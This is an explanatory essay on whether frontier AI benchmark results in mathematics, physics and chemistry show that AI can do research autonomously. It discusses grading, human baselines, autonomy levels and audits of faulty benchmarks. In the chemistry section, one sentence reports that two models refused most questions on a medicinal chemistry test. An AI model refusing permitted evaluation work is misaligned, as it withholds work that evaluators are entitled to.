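# Whether frontier AI performance on expert benchmarks translates into autonomous research and invention

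## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. They are currently the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and a few others. Researchers compare them mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. Many of the harder benchmarks consist of questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry at the level of a doctoral student or a practising specialist. When a model does well on them, people draw two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The competence claim is that the model answers expert-level questions about as well as experts do. The autonomy claim is that AI systems can take a piece of research or an invention from a problem to a tested result without substantial human direction.

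The competence claim may be good evidence for the autonomy claim, but it does not entail it. In an examination, the examiner has already picked a problem worth posing and stated it precisely enough to have one answer. The candidate knows that the answer exists and that known methods will probably reach it, and someone else marks the work. A researcher starts without most of this: the problem may be badly posed or have no solution, the right measurement may not exist yet, and there is no answer key to check the result against. Universities treat passing examinations and doing research as separate achievements, so a physics student who has passed every examination still has to write a thesis. Supervisors have long experience of how well examination results predict research ability in students, but for AI models that relation still has to be measured.

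Psychologists call the general problem one of construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon, and construct validity as the degree to which the score is evidence about that phenomenon. In one of their examples, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer, and the metric is an exact match with the right one. The task can be a poor test of the phenomenon, or the metric a poor measure of success at the task. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers meant it to measure. Yet *Quantifying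 construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

### How a benchmark works

The simplest benchmark item is a closed question, which has a single definite answer. The benchmark's makers supply that answer as a reference solution, and a response earns credit if its final answer matches, regardless of how it got there. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, add that any equivalent mathematical form should count. The marker is often a verifier, a program that automatically checks whether an output is correct, and a crude verifier will reject √2/2 when the reference solution is 1/√2. Other verifiers need no reference solution. For example, a test suite runs code to see whether it works, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step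 of a formal proof.

Much of research has no single right answer. A literature review or an experimental design can be good in several ways, so graders use a rubric, a list of criteria by which a person or a model marks open-ended work. You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, combine a rubric with a verifier. An AI system receives a goal much like the one a supervisor would give at the start of a project, and it must return numerical results and a paper. (A test of this type is a whole-project benchmark.) Test scripts check the numbers. The rubric, which comes from the physicist who did the original research, contains "blockers", requirements essential to scientific validity that the work either meets or fails, and "non-blockers", each with a weight *w* from 1 to 10 and a score *s* of 0, 1 or 2. If the numbers are wrong or any blocker fails, the total is zero. Otherwise it is

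100 × Σ*ws* / 2Σ*w*.

A paper with two non-blockers of weights 6 and 4, scored 2 and 1, gets 100 × (12 + 4)/20 = 80. Under this rubric, good writing cannot make up for a wrong result. The reviewer is an AI system with access to the record of the work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends frequently calibrating such graders against expert judgement, because research quality is partly subjective.

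The order in which a benchmark is built and run also matters. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) admitted a task to its physics benchmark, PhysClosureBench, only after a successful reproduction of the reference result. It hid the grading criteria from the systems under test and settled the rubric before running any model. If graders adjust a rubric after seeing the answers, the score partly reflects their reaction to those answers.

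Calling a score "expert level" requires an expert baseline, which is the score that qualified people get on the same questions. The baseline's meaning depends on who those people were, how long they had and whether they could look things up. For example, a condensed-matter theorist who answers cosmology questions in half an hour is an expert only in a loose sense. Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% of the articles they reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline. Without one, readers can compare a model's score of 80% with other models' scores and with full marks, but not with human performance.

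Benchmarks also become less informative over time, through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates one model from another, and You and colleagues note that models saturate closed questions quickly. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data, or in search results that the model can open during the test, so a high score may reflect recall. Ansari and colleagues presume that this risk is lower for new questions written by specialists than for questions from public exercises and examinations. That advantage fades once the new questions circulate with their answers.

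### Counting repeated attempts

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so evaluators usually let it try each question several times. They report mean@k, the share of correct answers averaged over k attempts at each question, or pass@k, the share of questions the model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model tries each of three questions four times and gets 4, 2 and 0 attempts right, six of its twelve answers are correct, so mean@4 is 50%. It has solved two of the three questions at least once, so pass@4 is 67%.

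Evaluators can also estimate pass@k from more than k attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* sets out the method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in their paper on the code-writing model Codex. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives it as follows: if a model makes n attempts at a question and c are correct, the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains a correct one is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average over all questions is pass@k. In the example, pass@2 is the average of 1, 5/6 and 0, which is 61%. Pass@1 comes out at 50%, the same as mean@4, since both estimate the chance of success on a single try. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent of one another.

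Which figure matters depends on how someone can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. For a formal proof, pass@4 fairly measures what a user gets from four attempts, because the proof assistant identifies the valid one. But if an engineer has to work out which of four conflicting designs for a bridge bearing is sound, she has done part of the job that an autonomous system would need to do itself. For cases where consistency matters, Anthropic describes a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. In the example it is 33% for k = 4.

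### Models, agents and scaffolds

A model by itself takes in text or images and returns an output. An agent is a model that works over many steps with tools such as a code interpreter, a browser or laboratory machines. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools, runs its commands and returns the results. A rollout, which Anthropic calls a trial, is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic also stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, so a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. Scaffolds also complicate the autonomy claim. If a scaffold's instructions require a control experiment, a comparison with a baseline and a second reading of the draft, its programmers have already made some of the methodological choices.

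### Human direction as a matter of degree

A research project involves at least five decisions: which problem to study, what idea to propose, how to design the test, how to carry it out and how to judge the result. Either a person or an AI system can make each one, and a system works without substantial human direction to the extent that it makes them itself.

Several published schemes make similar distinctions. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems by who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles execution and recovery from faults, and who determines whether the evidence supports the claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) separates initiative and execution from judgement, because a system can automate research tasks without automating the scientific judgement about them.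 Other schemes rank autonomy by level. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, whose robot scientist Adam ran its own yeast experiments in the 2000s, proposes levels from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system selects and runs experiments within a question that people have set. At level 4, it forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses within a broad field, while people fix the high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. At level 5, it also identifies which problems are important.

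Autonomy levels from different scales are not directly comparable, though. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, a researcher still supplies the idea and plan, checks the results and decides what merits publication. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) defines its top level as the entire cycle of discovery with minimal human intervention. A single rating can also hide differences between tasks within one project, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on the development of an open model, recommends describing autonomy task by task. Using the five decisions avoids both problems but does not produce a single rating.

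Human direction seems to stop being substantial somewhere near King's level 4, though any line is partly a convention. A person who sets a broad goal, a budget and some safety limits does roughly what a funder does for human scientists, and we don't usually say that the funder did the research. But someone who supplies the key idea, or spots the one good proposal among thirty bad ones, is doing research. Xu and colleagues would also count human work before, during and after a project. Unattended running time can overstate autonomy because it leaves out the work of the people who built the apparatus, wrote the protocol and confirmed the product.

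The same result can be assisted or largely autonomous, depending on who did which parts of the work. In an invented example, a new coating keeps frost off the outdoor coil of a heat pump for twice as long as the usual one. The result is assisted if an engineer noticed the frost, suspected that a certain additive would help, asked a model for mixing ratios and some plotting code, had a technician run the comparison and concluded that the effect was real. It is largely autonomous if she gave an agent only the goal of reducing frost, a budget and a list of forbidden chemicals. The agent then found the additive, planned a comparison with uncoated coils, sent the protocol to a robotic laboratory, threw out a batch in which the sprayer had clogged and reported the same measurements, although the engineer still chose the problem. If the agent had instead offered her forty additives and she had picked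 this one because she remembered something similar on aircraft wings, it would no longer be obvious whose idea it was. Only a record of the work could help, and even that might not be enough. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicts that credit will be hard to assign afterwards once researchers routinely pass ideas back and forth with models.

Autonomy is also distinct from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can change without changing the model. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, a discovery system with three modes, ranging from review of every new objective and analysis by scientists to no review. Close supervision therefore does not show that a system needed it. King remarks that a system at level 5 might still produce trivial or incorrect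 work.

### Invention and optimisation

In ordinary terms, an invention is something new that works and is useful. Patent law has its own test, conception, which concerns who formed the idea in their mind. Ding and colleagues distinguish novelty as judged by a panel from novelty that survives a literature check and a test. Depending on the invention, showing that it works may take a proof, a program run or a physical experiment. Usefulness is the vaguest of the three criteria. According to the RAND commentary, it is not very hard to reach a correct new result, for instance by chaining a few known facts together, and the hard part is finding one that matters. Duede, a philosopher at Purdue University, separates creative approaches from creative products. An invention requires a new product but not a new approach, so even a dull search through ten thousand mixtures may turn up something new.

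Such a search is only part of inventing. A self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments and machines carry them out, might look for the electrolyte with the highest conductivity. King notes that it can do this efficiently without stating or testing any hypothesis. People chose the goal, the way to measure it and the ingredients the machines could mix. Conductivity may also be a proxy for what they want, and Xu and colleagues point out that a better electrolyte still needs a test in a battery cell. The boundary between search and invention is not sharp, since an optimiser can find a mixture that nobody expected. But if people chose both the problem and the measure of success, the result is weak evidence that the system could have chosen them itself.

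### What each kind of evidence could establish

Scores on closed questions are direct evidence about the competence claim if the expert baseline is fair and the questions are sound. Expert audits can establish whether the questions and marking are sound. The scores test only a narrow part of the autonomy claim, namely whether a model can find and carry out a solution to a problem that someone else chose, posed and will mark. Theoretical arguments can identify what else research requires, but they cannot measure how much of it a particular model has.

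Whole-project benchmarks leave more decisions to the model, including the design of the test and some of the judging, but benchmark developers still choose the problem and usually know that it has an answer. Experts judging open-ended work can consider questions that have no reference solution, but a proposal that impresses them may fail when tried. Comparisons across models could show that test scores predict research performance, but even a strong correlation would not show whether the best model is good enough to work alone.

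A new theorem or a working device shows that a system contributed to something nobody had done before. A proof that a computer can check leaves little doubt about correctness, while a physical experiment has to deal with faults and unexpected behavior in real materials. Xu and colleagues insist on counting attempted trials, valid observations and confirmed claims separately, because a machine can complete many experiments without establishing anything. Supporting the autonomy claim also requires a record of who made the five decisions and how many attempts failed, since one success in ten attempts is a very different achievement from one in ten thousand. Measurements of working research can show how much people steer the systems in practice and whether AI saves them time, but the results depend on cost, habit and caution as well as on what the systems could do if left alone.

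## Examination and benchmark scores in mathematics, physics and chemistry

The best evidence for the competence claim comes from closed questions. The leading models now score at or near full marks both on contest mathematics and on much harder problems that professional mathematicians wrote to test the limits of AI. By the end of 2025, they had also passed the usual expert baseline on multiple-choice questions in physics and chemistry. They did much worse on longer questions modelled on research, though the published scores for those are older. The human side of the comparison is weak because few people have taken these tests, some of them had to work very fast, and several tests have no measured expert score.

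### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for students under 20 who have not started university. Each country may send up to six contestants. They work alone on six problems over two days, for four and a half hours a day, without calculators or books. A complete solution earns 7 points, so the maximum score is 42. Chen (2026) explains in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that contestants must write a rigorous proof, without logical errors or missing conditions, and not just give an answer.

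AI systems went from a silver-medal score to full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in two years. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, specialised systems that relied on formal languages, together scored 28 points, which met the silver standard. They took two to three days to solve four problems (Google DeepMind, 2025). In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold, and five human contestants scored the full 42. At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, seven of the 666 contestants scored 42. So did two AI systems, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and the models had to solve them within a time limit and without human help. The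 olympiad's organisers graded the solutions.

A perfect score no longer seems to require an exceptional model. Chen notes that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest model in its family. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported the full 42 points for each. His informal trial lacked the safeguards of the official entries, but its results fit the general trend.

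Seven of the 666 papers, about 1%, were perfect, so the AI systems matched the very best of a group that national competitions had already selected. The contestants are gifted teenagers rather than professional mathematicians, though a research mathematician might well do worse at the olympiad than a student who has trained for it for years. Olympiad problems have fairly short solutions that use elementary methods. The result is strong evidence that models can find and write out a difficult proof, but less direct evidence about professional mathematics.

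### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath is closer to professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, maintains its 338 original problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest several days. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 problems, ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. The other 43 form Tier 4, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* classes as research-level mathematics.

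The model submits each answer as a short Python function that returns, say, an integer or an algebraic expression, and a verifier marks it. The model may run its own Python code while it works. It can use up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), but the scaffold forces it to submit at 660,000. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing.

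Unlike the olympiad, FrontierMath doesn't give credit for proofs. Suppose the problem is to find how many objects of a certain kind exist in dimension 50. A model could compute the first few cases, guess the pattern and submit the right number without knowing why the pattern holds. Mathematicians also guess from small cases, but they can't publish the guess as a theorem. A high FrontierMath score could therefore come from a mixture of derivation and guessing, and the score alone doesn't show how much of each.

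To protect FrontierMath against contamination, Epoch AI has published only twelve of its problems, two of them from Tier 4, and evaluates models on the rest. But OpenAI, which funded the benchmark's development, can see part of it. Before a revision in June 2026, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If that access had inflated scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on the problems the company had seen. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones held back. On Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had every problem but lacked the solutions to 53 of them. There the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

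Errors were the larger problem. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checking, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. The changes affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. Scores from before June 2026 probably understate what the models could do, because the grading program would have rejected correct answers where the stored answer was wrong. Those scores are also not strictly comparable with later ones.

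### Scores on FrontierMath

Even allowing for that, scores on Tier 4 have risen steeply. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 or 6%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and zero for most of its rivals. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, and eight different problems (17%) across the two (pass@2), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in the first half of 2026.

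OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on the corrected version of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that remain private. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have solved nearly all of those that OpenAI cannot see, so the company's access to the others can hardly explain the result. OpenAI did report the model's best score at any effort setting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* had also cautioned that OpenAI's own runs of earlier models might use a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Such differences could matter a good deal for a score of 40%, but a score of 97.6% means the tier is saturated regardless.

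Forecasts based on repeated attempts did not anticipate that new models would solve problems that had seemed out of reach. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) pooled many runs of several models to estimate how much of the benchmark was solvable in principle with the models of the day. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, but only one that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent did better with half as many runs, solving 14 problems that nothing else had, which Epoch AI attributes to its being the only model that could search the web. Repeating the same model had nearly stopped producing new solutions, whereas adding a tool still produced them.

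Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index, 164 to 167. Despite its record in mathematics, GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of the 68 open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it in *FrontierMath Erdős*, with a budget of $300 per problem.

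### The human baseline for FrontierMath

Whether 97.6% is expert level depends on what experts would score, and the only direct evidence comes from one contest. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, it was held on March 30, 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a $10,000 prize pool. About forty people competed in eight teams of four or five. Roughly half were outstanding undergraduates and half were subject experts, meaning people who had a graduate degree in a field or were working towards a doctorate in it. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions. Participants could search the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

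*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by Epoch AI, reports that the average human team solved 19% of 23 questions, with most teams between 13% and 26%. The best model available at the time, o4-mini at its medium setting, solved five (22%). Together, the teams solved 35%, including all five that the model solved. The average understates human performance because no team had an expert in each of the four advanced fields, but the combined figure overstates it relative to the model's, because it amounts to giving people eight attempts at each question (pass@8) and the model one (pass@1).

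Epoch AI then tried to adjust the human scores for difficulty, because research-level questions made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark. Reweighting raised the scores to about 30% for the average team and 52% for all the teams combined. But the same method predicts about 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark. The author therefore doubted the adjustment, though he still thought 30 to 50% was the most informative range for human performance.

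The time limit may be the bigger distortion. A team of five working for 4.5 hours has 22.5 person-hours, or just under one hour per question, for problems that typically take a specialist several hours. The competition measured what good mathematicians can do quickly, partly outside their own fields. People would surely score far higher with a week and the right specialist on each problem. Models, by contrast, are fast and have very broad knowledge, and o4-mini usually took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

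The competition also contained no Tier 4 problems, so the best-known recent score has no human score to compare it with. A human score would be hard to produce because the problems come from so many branches that no mathematician has professional knowledge of them all, and a panel that covered every branch would not resemble any actual researcher. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly beats every individual on the whole set, but a specialist with several free days might still match it on a given problem.

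### GPQA

GPQA was long the standard test for comparing AI models with experts in physics and chemistry. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions so that a web search would not easily reveal the answers. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPQA appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts about 70%. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%. By September 2026 the test was saturated. GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset, and the five rival models in OpenAI's table scored between 92.6% and 95.3%.

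The experts held or were pursuing a doctorate in the question's field. Their score varies slightly with the version of the test. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, gives 65% for the full set of 448 questions. An expert score this far below 100% might mean that the questions are very hard, that some are faulty, or that the experts were outside their own specialities. The models now score well above the experts, whichever expert figure is used.

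Multiple choice inflates low scores, too, because guessing among four options yields 25% on average. A common correction takes a score of *s* per cent and estimates the share of questions answered without guessing as (*s* − 25)/75. By that measure, the share was about 19% for GPT-4, 60% for the experts and 95% for GPT-6 Astra. The format also provides a short list guaranteed to contain the right answer, which a working scientist never gets.

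### FrontierScience and a sample question

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built FrontierScience to replace tests of this type. It covers physics, chemistry and biology in two tracks. For the Olympiad track, 42 former medallists and national coaches wrote short-answer questions at least as hard as those of the international science olympiads. For the Research track, 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote subproblems from their own fields that should take at least three to five hours to solve. The team published 100 Olympiad questions and 60 Research questions from more than 700 candidate questions. It kept the rest private to check later whether the published ones have leaked into training data.

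In one published physics question from the Olympiad track, two masses, M₁ and M₂, are a distance R apart in a coordinate system that rotates with them, so that both appear motionless. The origin is their centre of mass, and α = M₂/(M₁+M₂) is the second mass's share of the total. The task is to find the point on the negative x-axis where a small third mass would also stay motionless, keeping only terms up to the first power of α.

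The solver first needs the positions. Since the origin is the centre of mass, M₁ must lie at −αR and M₂ at (1−α)R. Next comes the speed of rotation, for which the question supplies only a symbol, Ω. It follows from the fact that gravity holds the two masses in their orbits, so that Ω² = G(M₁+M₂)/R³. If the third mass sits at x = −uR, the outward centrifugal effect has to balance two gravitational pulls, and after division by common factors the condition is

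u = (1−α)/(u−α)² + α/(u+1−α)².

Because u is 1 when α is zero, the solver can write u = 1 + kα for small α and look for k. To first order, the left side is 1 + kα and the right side is 1 + (5/4 − 2k)α, so k = 5/12. The reference answer is the point (−R[1 + 5α/12], 0).

The problem requires little physics beyond a good first-year course, but there are several places to make a mistake. For example, someone who measures the distance from M₁ instead of the centre of mass gets R(1 − 7α/12), which is correct for that distance but receives no credit. However, the point is well known to astronomers as the third Lagrange point, and introductions to the subject print this approximation. Wang and colleagues required new questions but allowed question writers to rework existing ideas, and here a model trained on such texts could have reproduced the answer without deriving it.

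### Rubrics and scores on FrontierScience

An answer in the Research track is an essay or a long derivation, which GPT-5 marks against a 10-point rubric. Each rubric item names a specific requirement, such as an equation the answer must contain or an effect it must explain, and some items allow half a point. An answer with at least 7 points counts as a success. GPT-5 is instructed to follow the rubric even where the rubric appears wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5's marks did not differ meaningfully from those of human graders.

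The headline percentage is the share of successes, not the share of points. A model that earned 6.5 points on every question would score 0%, while one that earned full marks on a quarter of the questions and nothing on the rest would score 25%, despite earning far fewer points overall.

In the first results, from December 2025, GPT-5.2 led both tracks, with 77.1% on Olympiad questions, averaged over 20 attempts, and 25% on Research questions, averaged over 30. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad track. The models could not browse the web. With less reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 67.5% on Olympiad questions and 18% on Research questions. Wang and colleagues found that the models failed mostly because of errors of logic or calculation, wrong facts, and a poor grasp of specialised concepts.

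Some of the drop from 77% to 25% is probably due to the difference between examinations and research, but the two tracks also award credit differently. The examination track needs a single correct expression, while the research track needs seven points out of ten on a specialist's list. Some of those lists may also be too narrow. In one chemistry question, the model must explain how altering certain nitrogen atoms changes phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped dyes, and which synthetic method makes the alteration possible. The question does not name the method, but one rubric point requires a thiolate-mediated reaction. Other points depend on describing rings with 16 and 17 shared electrons, and the sample response that Wang and colleagues print discusses rings with 20 or 22. A chemist who had not read about that particular work might make the same mistake, so the question tests knowledge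 of a result as much as the ability to reason towards one.

The scores are also lower because the question writers tried their questions on OpenAI's internal models and changed or dropped those that the models handled well. Wang and colleagues expect this to count against OpenAI's models in comparisons with others, so the one-point lead over Gemini means very little. They were surprised that GPT-5 did as well as its successor GPT-5.2 on the Research track and better than GPT-5.1. One possible explanation is that GPT-5, which was also the grader, preferred its own way of answering, but they report no test of this.

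Most importantly for the competence claim, nobody has measured how human experts do on FrontierScience. Wang and colleagues leave a human baseline to future work and point out that each question might need its own specialists. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether 25% is far below what a good postdoctoral researcher would score in a neighbouring field.

These scores are also old for this field. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2, but it left FrontierScience out of its September 2026 table for GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-5.2's 25% remains the reference point. Research scores have probably risen since then, because GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 15 points higher on the corrected FrontierMath problems than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is itself newer than GPT-5.2.

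Newer physics results mostly compare models with each other, not with physicists. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on the hard part of the second version of CritPt, a benchmark of unpublished research-level physics problems. Expert audits have changed the scores on several physics benchmarks.

### Chemistry

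The models scored highest in chemistry on both tracks of FrontierScience. Physics came second and biology last on the Olympiad track, and the two swapped places on the Research track. The Research ranking is less reliable than it looks because that track has only 20 questions per subject, so each question is worth five percentage points. Repeating each question 30 times reduces the effect of chance on each answer but doesn't enlarge the sample of questions.

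The published samples suggest that models score higher in chemistry than in physics on the Research track because more of the chemistry points can be earned independently. One chemistry question describes the two-stage synthesis of a plastic that conducts electricity, and asks why chemists would make it in two stages, how the second reaction proceeds and why the product should conduct. An answer earns one point for linking the flatness of the molecule's backbone to its conductivity, and another for saying why one type of catalyst is more reactive than an alternative. A model with broad knowledge of chemistry can earn many such points even if it misses others. The physics sample, on waves in a magnetised plasma, mostly awards points for exact equations that build on earlier ones, so one early algebra mistake can lose several points. This explanation is a guess from a few examples, but it would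 fit the errors of logic and calculation that Wang and colleagues found.

The short chemistry questions give the solver a lot of help as well. In one, the solver has to identify a chain of five unknown compounds. The clues for the first are its molar mass of 96.08 grams per mole, its five-membered aromatic ring and its production from sugars such as xylose. These leave few candidates besides furfural, a common industrial chemical. The later compounds come with similar clues. A chemist identifying an unknown sample has to obtain this information first, usually from spectra, which show how the sample absorbs light or responds to a magnetic field. The spectra may be noisy, and the sample may be a mixture. FrontierScience is text-only, so its questions cannot include images of raw spectra, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover laboratory work.

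It is also weak evidence that a model can plan a synthesis. Explaining a route that someone else devised is much easier than finding one, roughly as following a proof is easier than inventing it. A planner has to choose among thousands of possible routes and judge which reactions will work on the particular molecule, using starting materials that a laboratory can buy. Published reactions are an incomplete guide because chemists report successes far more often than failures.

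Researchers have compared models with practising chemists on more ordinary questions. In the best-known comparison, ChemBench, Mirza and colleagues (2024) gave models and chemists questions from across chemistry. The best models outscored the best chemists in the study on average, but they still failed some basic tasks and were overconfident. Averaging across topics favours broad knowledge, where models have their greatest advantage over any one person, and a chemist would normally look up an unfamiliar fact or ask a colleague.

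The latest scores in applied chemistry are lower. GPT-6 Astra scored 49.3% on MedChemBench, OpenAI's internal test of medicinal chemistry, against 47.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain in mathematics was much larger, so progress on hard proofs and calculations does not seem to carry over automatically to questions about drug molecules. OpenAI gives no expert score for the test. It could not compare the model with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because those models refused most of the questions.

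## Expert audits of the benchmarks themselves

Faults in a benchmark can make a model look weaker than it is. Physics was a likely example in the summer of 2026, when scores still looked poor compared with those in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt and 47.3% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). HLE has 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields. Yet physicists who used the models at work thought much more highly of them than one would expect from the scores. In September 2026 Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, published an audit in which physicists checked the questions, the answer keys and the marking.

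### The Yale audit of six physics benchmarks

Three of the six benchmarks draw on existing exercises and examinations: UGPhysics (undergraduate physics), PHYBench (up to olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (more advanced problems). Specialists wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (most frontier areas of physics). The audit covered only closed questions in text form and took 100 from each of the three public-source benchmarks.

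The auditors were faculty members and graduate researchers, and each problem went to someone with expertise in its subfield. They gave every case one of three labels. A model error means the question and the reference solution are sound but the model's answer is wrong. A grader error means the question, the reference solution and the model's answer are all sound, but the grader rejected the answer. A benchmark error means the question or the reference solution is defective. A missing assumption counts as a benchmark error only if a solver needs it and cannot infer it from the question.

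The auditors excluded defective questions from HLE-Physics and the public-source sets. In CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired defective questions where they could, for example by adding a boundary condition or stating a convention, and excluded the rest. Ansari and colleagues then reran the models on the remaining questions and used a language model to judge whether two answers agree. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. All scores are mean@4 except the original CritPt score, which is a mean@5 from Artificial Analysis.

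| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score | Corrected pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 94.4% |

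On the three public-source sets, 148 of the 152 audited cases were not model errors. On HLE-Physics, the auditors attributed 8 of 98 cases to model error.

### Correct answers that graders rejected

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls lie touching on a smooth surface with a rope around them, and a fourth ball of the same weight P rests on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope. The four centres form a regular tetrahedron. Each lower ball carries a third of the top ball's weight, and the slanted contact also pushes it outwards with a force of P/(3√2). The rope leaves each ball in two directions 60° apart, so it pulls the ball inwards with a force of √3 T. The two forces balance when

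T = P/(3√6),

which was GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. The reference answer is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives √6P/(3 × 6), so the two are equal. PHYBench's grader scores an answer by how closely its written form resembles the reference formula, and it gave this one zero.

Grader errors account for 40 of the 56 audited cases on PHYBench and 48 of the 74 on PRISM-Physics. UGPhysics had only three grader errors. Its grading already included a language model that could recognise equivalent expressions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the benchmark before any correction.

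In other cases, the fault lay in the question or its answer key. An HLE question about the apparent angles between four stars asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ₁₄ to 1 − cos θ₃₄. Neither quantity can be negative, but the reference answer was −√2. An auditor traced the mistake to the last line of arithmetic and got 2 − √2, as the model had. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight without supplying any distance or timing data. The key gives 33 nanoseconds, and the model replied that the answer could not be determined. In a CritPt challenge on a model of magnetism, the energy differs by a factor of four between two common definitions of spin, and the question did not specify which to use.

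### How far the corrected scores can be trusted

On HLE-Physics and the public-source sets, the auditors saw only questions on which the grader had rejected every answer GPT-5.6 Sol gave in a preliminary run. Nobody checked the questions the model had apparently got right, although in some of them the model's answer and the answer key may both have been wrong in the same way. The audit could therefore raise a score much more easily than lower it.

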